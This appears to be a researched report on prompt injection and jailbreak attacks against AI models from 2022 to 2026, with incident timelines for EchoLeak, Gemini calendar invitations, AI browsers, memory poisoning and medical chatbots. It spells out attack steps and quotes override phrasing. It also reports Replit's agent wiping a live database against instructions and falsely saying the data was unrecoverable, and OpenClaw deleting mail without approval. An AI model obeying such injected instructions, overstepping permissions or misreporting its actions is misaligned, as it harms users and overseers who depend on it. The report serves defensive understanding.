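In the earliest jailbreaks, users told the model to ignore its rules. Users then turned to role play, such as asking the model to play a character with no restrictions. In 2023 researchers found strings of characters that worked on several models when added to a forbidden request. Later methods disguised the request as a picture made of typed characters, or led up to it over many messages. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) observe that each jailbreak becomes less effective as developers update their models, but that new ones keep working.

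An indirect injection can include a jailbreak, but often doesn't need one. Models learn to refuse requests for dangerous information, whereas forwarding an email or accepting an invitation is part of an assistant's normal work and is harmful here only because the wrong person asked for it.

### The comparison with SQL injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt, which the model followed. It did the same after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A Twitter user had used the phrase in May 2022, and the company Preamble had reported the flaw to OpenAI that month, but Willison's post made the name popular.

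Prompt injection is named after SQL injection. Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. A poorly written website might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a username. A visitor could then type something that ends the intended command and starts another, such as one that deletes all the records. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the username to the database separately, so the database never treats the username as part of the command.

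Willison hoped for something similar in LLMs, with one channel for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model already had separate fields for the two, but it still followed instructions in the data field. Another idea was to put the untrusted text in quotation marks using a strict format, but somebody soon found a way around that too. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". In April 2023 he added that separating the channels looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing design of LLMs.

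Prompt injection and SQL injection both come from mixing instructions with data. But the comparison is misleading about the remedy, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. Engineers can enforce a boundary between commands and data in a database because it handles them differently, whereas an LLM does not. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Google's security team has a similar view, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

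A database also responds to the same command in the same way every time, while an LLM may ignore an injection once and follow it on the next attempt, so passing a test is weaker evidence that the system is secure. Filters can't list every attack, because an instruction can be phrased in endless ways and can also be placed in an image or a sound recording. SQL injection mostly affects a database, whereas prompt injection can affect anything the assistant is able to do.

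David C prefers a comparison with the "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore consider the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to all the model's tools. Even the comparison with SQL injection is discouraging, because SQL injection became rare on websites only after about a decade of break-ins had led to safer software.

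### From a Twitter bot to Bing Chat

Three days after Willison's first post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to anyone who mentioned remote work. People quickly got it to reveal its instructions, and one user got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The bot could only post replies, so the main harm was embarrassment to the company.

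Microsoft's Bing Chat, an LLM connected to a search engine, had the same weakness when it appeared in February 2023. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to disclose its instructions by telling it to ignore its previous instructions and asking what was written at the start of the document. These were direct injections, and the attackers learned only what the developer had written.

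Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that outsiders could attack other people's assistants. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, so the researchers hid instructions in web pages on their own computer and then asked it ordinary questions. In one test, they hid an instruction to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. When the researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather, Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. The user replied that they were a journalist, and it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it urged the user to follow a link containing that name, which would have sent the name to the attacker.

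The hidden text gave only the goal, and the model produced the conversation itself. In another test, it offered the user a fake Amazon gift card and said the offer would end soon, although nobody had told it to create urgency. Bing Chat's filter also checked what the user typed more strictly than what the model read. The assistant ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak but complied when the jailbreak was in a web page.

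Some of Greshake and colleagues' other attacks needed abilities that few products had yet, so the researchers built a simple assistant with email and a memory. An injected email made the assistant send copies of the same instructions to everyone in the address book. In a separate test, the assistant saved to its memory an injection that only made it talk like a pirate. It went back to normal after a restart, but obeyed the injection again once the user asked it to recall their last conversation. These tests put nobody outside the research team at risk, but commercial assistants soon had both email and memory.

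### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers that can search their email, files and chats. The security company Aim Security spent about three months studying how it worked, and in January 2025 told Microsoft that a single email could make it leak a company's data. Aim called the attack EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how it got past four protections in turn:

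1. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injections in incoming text. The attacker worded the email as a normal request to a colleague, so the classifier let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and its search retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put confidential details from the documents into a web address in its answer. A filter removed outside links, but missed links written in a less common format.
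3. An employee might not have clicked on a link, so the attacker made it the address of an image. The program that displayed the answer loaded images automatically, and requesting the image would send the details to whoever owned the address.
4. The program refused to load images from unknown websites. It did trust a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch other pages, and the attacker sent the request through that.

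The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. Accounts differ on whether the victim has to do anything at all. Reddy and Gujral describe an employee who asks Copilot a question, while Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune that Copilot reads email in the background.

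Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, found further problems in May and took five months in all, which Gruss considered very long. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim published the attack on 11 June 2025, and said that no customers were affected. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It worked against a real product, but only researchers are known to have carried out the attack.

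*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to an outside address. The tool sent the data from its own servers, so a victim's employer might have found no trace of the theft on company computers or networks. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no evidence of victims.

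In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak, The Next Web reported that the security company Varonis had combined three flaws in Copilot's search function into another attack, SearchLeak. One click on a genuine microsoft.com link could have given an attacker the user's emails, calendar entries and files. Microsoft rated the attack as critical.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an example of what he calls the "lethal trifecta", and wrote that similar attacks had already worked on a dozen products. The trifecta consists of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. Each can be harmless without the others:

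- An assistant with private data and a way out, but no untrusted text, never receives the attacker's instructions.
- An assistant with private data and untrusted text, but no way out, may give a wrong answer, but the attacker doesn't receive any data.
- An assistant with untrusted text and a way out, but no private data, has nothing worth stealing.

Removing one of the three is hard. An email assistant has two of them as soon as it starts work, because an inbox is full of private data and anyone who knows the address can add text to it. Even if the assistant can't send messages, data can still leave through a web search, a link or, as in EchoLeak, the loading of an image.

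The trifecta covers the conditions for stealing data, but other attacks require less. An injection that deletes appointments or unlocks a door requires only untrusted text and a tool that can perform the action, because the attacker doesn't need any data sent back.

### Calendar invitations and home devices

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. In one type of attack, the attacker sends an invitation with instructions in its title, which Gemini reads only when the user asks about upcoming events. Gemini could also control home devices, and the researchers used invitations to make it switch on a boiler and open the windows in an apartment.

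They demonstrated 14 scenarios. In some, Gemini deleted appointments or leaked emails. In others, it opened other apps on the phone to start a Zoom call that showed the user on video or load a web page that revealed the user's location. An attacker can send an invitation from anywhere, whereas the laser and ultrasound attacks on voice assistants required the attacker to be fairly close to the device.

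Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as a high or critical risk. They combined the possible damage with a likelihood score, the average of six ratings that included the equipment, skill and time an attacker would need. An attack that anyone with a laptop could prepare in a day would therefore score highly for likelihood even if nobody had ever tried it. The 73% figure reflects how easy and serious the attacks would be, not how many people will suffer one.

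The researchers used only their own accounts and reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to respond, then added confirmation requests before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injections. It said that all users had these protections before the attacks became public. Google also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working. Nassi and colleagues estimated that protections could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

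### AI browsers

An AI browser has an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. Ordinary browsers stop one website from reading what another displays, so a malicious page can't read the user's email in another tab. But the agent can move between the malicious page and the email, using accounts the user is already logged in to.

In June 2026 the security company LayerX demonstrated an attack on six AI browsers and browser extensions, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded only wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. After solving the puzzle, the AI agent was instructed to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirected to the user's work repository on GitHub, a site where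 programmers store code, and the agent copied login credentials and sent them to the attacker.

The attack combines an indirect injection with a jailbreak technique. The instructions came from a web page, but the agents followed them because the game had led them to treat the situation as fiction. All six agents leaked the credentials, and none identified the leak as a breach of its rules.

LayerX used a harmless test file, so nobody lost anything. By its account, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic attempted a fix that didn't work, and Perplexity closed the report without acting. The makers of the other three products, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, did not reply. This account gives only LayerX's side, and the company has an interest in browser security.

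### Recommendations planted in memory

Many assistants now save facts about their users between conversations, such as a preference for formal replies. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an instruction into this memory, where it can affect answers for weeks after the user has forgotten the page it came from. Unlike data poisoning, it changes one user's saved notes, not the model's parameters.

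Microsoft (2026) found businesses using prompt injection for advertising. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different such requests in links sent by email. The requests came from 31 companies, including a security company, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Free software for making the buttons is promoted as a way to get cited by AI.

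With these buttons, an outsider writes the text, as in an indirect injection, but the assistant receives it as the user's own message. A defence that treats user messages as trusted and web pages as untrusted would therefore treat this text as trusted.

Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many worked or whether anyone made a worse decision as a result. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and several methods no longer work on Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a business owner who invests everything in cryptocurrency on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical. A single saved preference would probably have a much smaller effect in most conversations, but it would be hard to notice. Users of most assistants can review saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

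### Attacks found in the wild

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents and compared them with the stages of a conventional malware attack, from getting in to spreading and causing damage. Early attacks covered about three of the paper's seven stages, and recent ones up to five. The number that covered at least four stages is 21 in the paper's summary but 15 in its introduction. The list mixes experiments with real incidents, so it is better evidence of what attackers could do than of what criminals do.

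Criminals had little reason to go to the trouble of calculating gradients to get past a payment filter, but prompt injection is easier because it needs no special equipment or knowledge of the model's parameters. If criminals were slow to use it, that was probably because few assistants could do anything profitable for them, or because older kinds of fraud still worked well enough.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web. The researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, for known patterns. They then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, many of which came from articles about prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek, the remaining injections included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, attempts to influence search results, helpful guidance for AI systems and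 some malicious attacks. A few pages tried to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's computer. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that Google thought these were unlikely to work and mostly found individuals experimenting or playing pranks with simple methods.

The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though the total could still be small. The search left out social media and could find only known patterns. It also covered public web pages, whereas an attack like EchoLeak arrives in a private inbox. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign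 of "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation".

Later reports describe clearer criminal intent. In March 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, reported its first case of someone using hidden instructions to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Gurucul's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes websites that imitated payment and cryptocurrency services and contained hidden instructions for agents. In August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

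By October, ordinary phishing emails were using the method. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Arntz (2026) warned consumers about the same tactic in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*. A fraudster who already sends millions of emails can add hidden text with almost no extra effort, so it may be worth doing even if it rarely works. The emails are good evidence that criminals are trying prompt injection, but they don't show that an assistant followed the hidden instructions. Most of these reports also come from companies that sell protection.

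Legitimate businesses have also used prompt injection, and not only for advertising. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that the Chinese cloud company had been prompting visiting AI agents to share data from their users' computers and the agents' own instructions. Alibaba Cloud had used the prompts to counter abuse of its services, and said it would stop using them.

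## Ordinary software flaws and accidents around the model, 2023 to 2026

A deployed model depends on databases, login pages, staff laptops and code borrowed from other projects, and a weakness in any of these can harm the people who rely on it. Some of the largest leaks from AI products came from such weaknesses, without anyone deceiving a model and in some cases without an attacker.

### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

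On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the leak to an error in redis-py, free code written outside the company. ChatGPT's servers kept users' details in a fast temporary store to avoid searching the main database for every request, and redis-py managed the shared connections to that store.

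Each connection worked like a pair of queues, with requests going in and answers coming out. Suppose Ana opens her billing page but cancels before the answer arrives. Her request has already gone in, so her details still come out and wait in the connection. The server then reuses the connection for Ben and takes Ana's details as the answer to his request. Usually the leftover data was the wrong type for the new request and the second user saw only an error message, but sometimes the type matched and that user could see the first user's data. The bug did little harm until 1 a.m. that Monday, Pacific time, when OpenAI made a change to its server that caused many more cancellations.

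Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active. These included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believes that very few people's details reached a stranger, because the stranger had to open a particular email or menu page during those hours. It fixed the bug and added a check that data from the store belongs to the user who requested it.

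An online shop using the same code could have had the same leak, but a shop doesn't usually hold a list of its customers' conversations. The titles of those conversations alone can reveal an illness or a debt.

### A hiring chatbot with the password 123456

Many McDonald's restaurants screen job applicants through the McHire website, which uses a chatbot called Olivia made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry looked for weaknesses in the site. HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail* reports that they first tried prompt injection, which failed. They then noticed a login link for Paradox.ai's staff and got in using "123456" as both username and password.

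Once inside, they found a flaw that Communications of the ACM calls an insecure direct object reference, which lets users retrieve records they have no right to see by asking for them directly. If each applicant has a number, for example, someone allowed to open record 1,000 can also retrieve record 999. Together, the password and the flaw exposed 64 million records, with names, email addresses and phone numbers.

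That figure covers all the records that were accessible, whether or not anyone took them. According to Paradox.ai, the researchers viewed five chats containing applicants' information, and nobody else had used the account. According to the timeline in Paganini's *McDonald’s job app exposes data of 64 Million applicants*, the password stopped working less than two hours after the researchers reported it.

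Paradox.ai described the login as a forgotten test account, unused since 2019, and the problem as an isolated one. Krebs on Security (2025) found reasons to doubt that it was isolated. That same June, malware on a Paradox.ai developer's own device had stolen hundreds of passwords, many weak or reused. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password, which modern cracking software can guess almost instantly, for the accounts of several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked. The company had passed two security audits in 2019, but its annual break-in tests since then had missed the old account.

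### Conversations left open

Intruders often don't need a password to read chat logs. Companies store the logs in rented online databases, and one wrong setting can let anyone on the internet read them.

In January 2026 the security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis found that anyone with a Google account could log in to the company web console for Bondu, a stuffed toy that talks to children through an AI model. The console exposed more than 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations, along with details such as names and birth dates. Bondu quickly took it offline and said it had found no sign that anyone else had accessed it. At about the same time, the technology news site 404 Media reported that a researcher had been able to read about 300 million messages from the app Chat & Ask AI. The app passes its users' questions to models made by larger companies, but the leak came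 from the app's own badly configured database, not from those models.

Medical records have leaked in the same way. Serviceaide, which sells AI software for help desks and office workflows, held patient data for Catholic Health, a hospital group in western New York, in a database that was open to the internet for almost seven weeks in autumn 2024. The company told US authorities in May 2025 that the exposure affected 483,126 people and that the data, which varied by person, could include diagnoses, prescriptions and social security numbers. It had no evidence that anyone copied the records, but couldn't rule it out. The leak shows that a hospital buying AI software may be giving one more company a copy of its patients' records, though it isn't evidence about the safety of Serviceaide's AI.

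### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This was more than four times the previous record for such a theft, according to *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (Deutscher, 2026). Binance published its explanation on 3 November. The table is based on reports of that explanation in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), so it is largely the company's own version of events.

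| Date | What the attackers did | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| June | Got an engineer on the wallet team to install a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing developer tools | A malicious search advertisement |
| September | Posed as recruiters and gave a second engineer a coding test that contained malware | The engineer ran the test on a work computer |
| 20 October | Used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet engineers, one of them the June victim | Not established |
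| 29 October | Ran their own program on Binance's servers and used it against the service that authorises payments | A stolen deployment token, a digital pass for installing software on the servers |
| 29 October, 20:05 to 20:09 UTC | Sent 233.46 million units of the currency XRP to themselves from five wallets, then took other currencies | The service authorised the payments |

Binance noticed the June infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's passwords. But the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) adds that the engineer had been trying to install a popular AI coding tool.

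The September approach began on a genuine recruitment site, where someone posing as a project director wrote to an engineer who was looking for a job. A supposed HR representative held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to build trust. Near the end of the next interview, with the supposed chief executive, the engineer was told to download the test. The test's code ran during installation and replaced part of a legitimate tool with a version that ran the attackers' commands. The engineer's security software didn't detect it.

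Binance says the attackers got its own system to approve the payments and never obtained its private keys, the secret codes that control the wallets. Deutscher reports that they had rehearsed for at least 36 hours, and that their malware then deleted itself and its activity logs, which made the investigation harder.

Binance paused withdrawals for almost two days and promised to cover the loss. By 3 November, other companies had frozen or intercepted around $2.85 billion of the stolen money. Brooks (2026) reports in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* that users got their money back, but Binance's emergency fund was down to about $500 million. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blame TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies it.

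### What part did AI play?

It isn't clear how much the attackers used their own AI. In Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026), Binance's co-chief executive Richard Teng lists "AI techniques" among their methods, a phrase that could refer to their own software or to Binance's tool. Landymore wonders whether the recruiter's photos and videos were AI-generated, but has no evidence for it.

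Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new thing about the theft was that the victim had AI. He thinks the attackers' use of AI is the wrong thing to look at. He says the poisoned download, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and over-broad permission were all familiar, and that "none of it required a model". He calls the theft the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

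Segal is probably right that the attackers could have managed the other steps without AI, though this doesn't show that they did. His claim about the tool is harder to assess, because the reports don't describe its purpose or how the attackers got from it to the other two computers. Intruders have long used their victims' own administration software to move between machines. If the attackers just used access that the second engineer already had through the tool, an ordinary remote-control program would have served them as well. If they manipulated the tool's model into doing something it should have refused, that manipulation contributed to the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling" fits either explanation. The company has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool had too much access or that too many people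 could use it.

Segal's advice has little to do with AI. He recommends running unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. He also wants employers to promise not to punish staff who report a suspicious job interview, since engineers may keep quiet to avoid admitting that they were looking for another job.

### Excessive permissions

Giving people or programs more permissions than they need rarely causes a break-in, but it greatly affects how much damage follows. A security executive quoted by Deutscher says companies should ask how far an attacker could get from one compromised workstation, and whether that workstation can reach critical services without a second check.

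An AI assistant can make a stolen login much more damaging. Suppose each employee of a company can use five of its 60 internal systems, so a thief with one employee's login can reach five. The company then installs an assistant that uses its own account to answer questions about all 60. Unless the assistant checks what each employee is allowed to see, the thief can now get information from all 60. If the assistant acts only with the rights of the person asking, the thief is again limited to five systems, but can still search them much faster than before.

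In a South Korean newspaper column on the Binance theft, the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) recommends separating permission to read from permission to change, and permission to write a message from permission to send it. An assistant that summarises documents doesn't need every customer's file, or the ability to send data to any address. Lee also points out that a valid login shows who is asking, but not whether the company would approve of the task. He wrote before Binance published its report, so his argument is about AI agents in general and isn't evidence of how this theft happened.

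Consumers face similar decisions when they connect agents to their accounts. In August 2026, two months before the theft, Binance launched Agent OS, which lets AI agents trade for its customers. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that Agent OS had no built-in loss limit. Customers could cap their losses only by limiting the subaccount the agent used. Without such a cap, a customer could lose as much money from an agent's bad decision as from a theft.

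### Agents that delete things by accident

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, and Lemkin recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones.

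Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on the owner's computer. She asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. When it started deleting messages, she used her phone to tell it to stop, but that didn't work, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

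Yue blamed the size of her inbox. An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agents doing long tasks replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. She said the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, where the conversation presumably never got long enough to need summarising.

Both accounts come from the owners' posts at the time, and two anecdotes can't show how common such accidents are. They do show that an instruction in a conversation is a weak safeguard. Yue wanted suggestions, but the agent had permission to delete. With read-only access to her mail, it could have lost the instruction without doing any harm.

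### A new kind of risk?

Little about the leaks is new to computer security. Weak passwords and open databases exposed people's data long before chatbots existed, and the remedies haven't changed. But the same mistake can do more harm here, because people tell a chatbot, a therapist's app or a toy things they would never type into an order form.

Accidents caused by agents are more plausibly a new kind of risk. Ordinary programs also delete the wrong files, but usually because of an error that a programmer can find and correct. Lemkin's and Yue's agents used permissions their owners had granted, but acted against their owners' instructions. Correcting one such failure does not guarantee that the next long conversation will go well.

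Long before they had AI agents, software teams separated test databases from live ones, kept backups and restricted who could delete records. These precautions still work, whether the threat to the data is a thief, a bug or a misunderstanding. But an agent that has to ask before every deletion saves its owner less time, and owners who get tired of approving requests may let it delete records without asking.

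## Medical assistants are talked into harmful advice, 2024 to 2026

A medical assistant can do harm even if it has no permission to change or delete anything, because a patient or doctor may act on what it writes. An attacker can place a prompt injection in a scan, a patient's notes or a guideline that the assistant looks up.

### Instructions hidden in cancer images

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four general-purpose models that accept both images and text. They used 18 images from patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and tissue slides. The researchers asked each model to describe the image and added an instruction to say that the organ looked healthy. They put this instruction in the typed request, on the image or on another image sent just before it. On images,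 they wrote it in clear, faint or tiny letters, and people would easily overlook the faint and tiny versions.

The table shows how often each model missed the cancer. There were 594 attacks in total.

| Model | No injection | With an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint letters worked about as well as clear ones against GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33% of cancers when the letters were faint, compared with 58% when they were clear.

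This attack requires only software that can add text to an image, whereas an adversarial example requires calculated changes to many pixels. The attacker may not have to break into the hospital, since hospitals often receive scans from outside practices, sometimes on an unprotected disc.

The researchers tried two remedies: telling the model to behave ethically, and having a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first answer. Neither remedy helped three of the four models, even when the two were combined. For the fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%.

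These models date from 2024 and were poor at the task even without an attack, missing between a sixth and two fifths of cancers that the researchers had chosen for being easy to see. Every image contained a cancer, so the study doesn't show whether a hidden instruction could make a model report one that isn't there.

### Dangerous drugs and harmless ginseng

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tried to make chatbots recommend unsuitable treatments. They simulated patients' conversations with three small commercial models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) in 12 scenarios. When the patient asked for a treatment, a program secretly added text to the message. In some scenarios, the added text used details of the patient's case to promote a product, such as red ginseng for diabetes.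 In the most dangerous scenarios, it cited invented studies or guidelines. One of these supported treating a pregnant woman's nausea with thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 conversations without an attack. All six exceptions involved Claude 3 Haiku, including all three thalidomide attempts, while the other two models made the unsafe recommendation every time. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the model still gave the bad advice after the patient asked whether the treatment was safe.

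In October 2025 the researchers tried a refined version of the thalidomide attack on three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it succeeded in 14 of 15 conversations. The sample is small, and all three companies have since released newer models, but the result shows that the weakness wasn't limited to small, cheap models.

The attack assumes that malicious software, such as a browser extension, can change the patient's messages before they reach the model. Such software could often change the chatbot's answer on the screen directly. But an attacker who manipulates the model doesn't have to prepare for the patient's next question, because the model produces an answer that fits the bad advice.

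Lee, Jun and colleagues call both methods prompt injection, but the invented studies also work as false evidence. The overall success rate gives ginseng for high blood pressure the same weight as thalidomide in pregnancy, and five of the 12 scenarios involved nothing more dangerous than ginseng.

### Grading the harm

*MPIB*, the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (Lee, Jang and Choi, February 2026), grades attacks by how much harm the resulting advice could do. It contains 9,697 test items, of which 1,226 are attacks. Some attacks are injected directly in the user's question, and others indirectly through a retrieved document, such as a fake guideline update.

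A separate model grades each answer from 0 (no harm) to 4. The researchers' "attack success rate" is the share of answers graded 2 or higher, and their "clinical harm event rate" is the share graded 3 or higher. Neither rate directly measures whether the model obeyed the injection, so an attack counts as a failure if the model obeyed but gave harmless advice.

The researchers tested 13 downloadable models on 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks. The table shows four of the models, without any added defence. Meditron was trained further on medical text, and MedGemma is Google's medical model.

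| Model | Direct, grade 2+ | Direct, grade 3+ | Indirect, grade 2+ | Indirect, grade 3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron 70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded equally often against Qwen and Llama, but they led to serious harm in one of 64 cases with Qwen and 24 of 64 with Llama. A hospital that compared the two models only by attack success rate would miss this difference. Choosing a medical model would not necessarily make the hospital safer. Meditron did worse than both general models on every measure, and MedGemma did much worse than Qwen on serious harm from indirect attacks.

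The grading model's output was unusable for about 27% of answers, and the researchers counted these as harmful, which may have inflated some of the rates. When other models regraded the indirect attacks, their judgments of whether the harm was serious matched the original grader's in only 75% to 79% of cases. The benchmark also assumes that the system has already retrieved the poisoned document. In practice, an attacker would first have to get the document into the collection and make it relevant enough for the search to find.

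### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in renewal decisions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic's founders expected tens of thousands of patients in the first year and hoped to add some new prescriptions later, such as antibiotics.

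Doctronic also has a public chatbot that gives medical advice and can arrange a video visit with a doctor. The security company Mindgard began testing it three days after the state's announcement. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes how its researchers got the chatbot to recite about 60 pages of its hidden instructions and then accept additions to them. The model's knowledge ended in June 2024, so the researchers could pass off invented announcements from fictitious health authorities as recent news.

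The chatbot then said that authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines, and it recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal. It also gave instructions for making the drug, though Mindgard could not judge whether they were chemically correct. It accepted a false claim that the standard dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, is 30 mg every 12 hours. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) describes this as triple the typical level for most adults.

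These attacks were mainly jailbreaks and direct prompt injections, since the user typed the false material. They affected only the researchers' own sessions, so most of the bad advice would have reached only the person who asked for it.

### How false advice could reach a doctor

More worryingly, after accepting the false OxyContin dose, the chatbot put it in the proposed treatment plan for a fictional patient with back pain. Before a video visit, the chatbot writes a note containing this plan and a summary of the patient's case, and Doctronic sends the note to the doctor. A doctor might be suspicious of a patient who asked for three times the normal dose, but in the note the dose looked like the chatbot's recommendation. According to the hidden instructions, doctors were available within 10 to 15 minutes of booking, which would leave little time to check the note.

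Doctronic also saved the note and added it to the model's input in later chats, so the false dose reappeared in a new conversation without further manipulation. A user could have deleted the original chat and left only the note.

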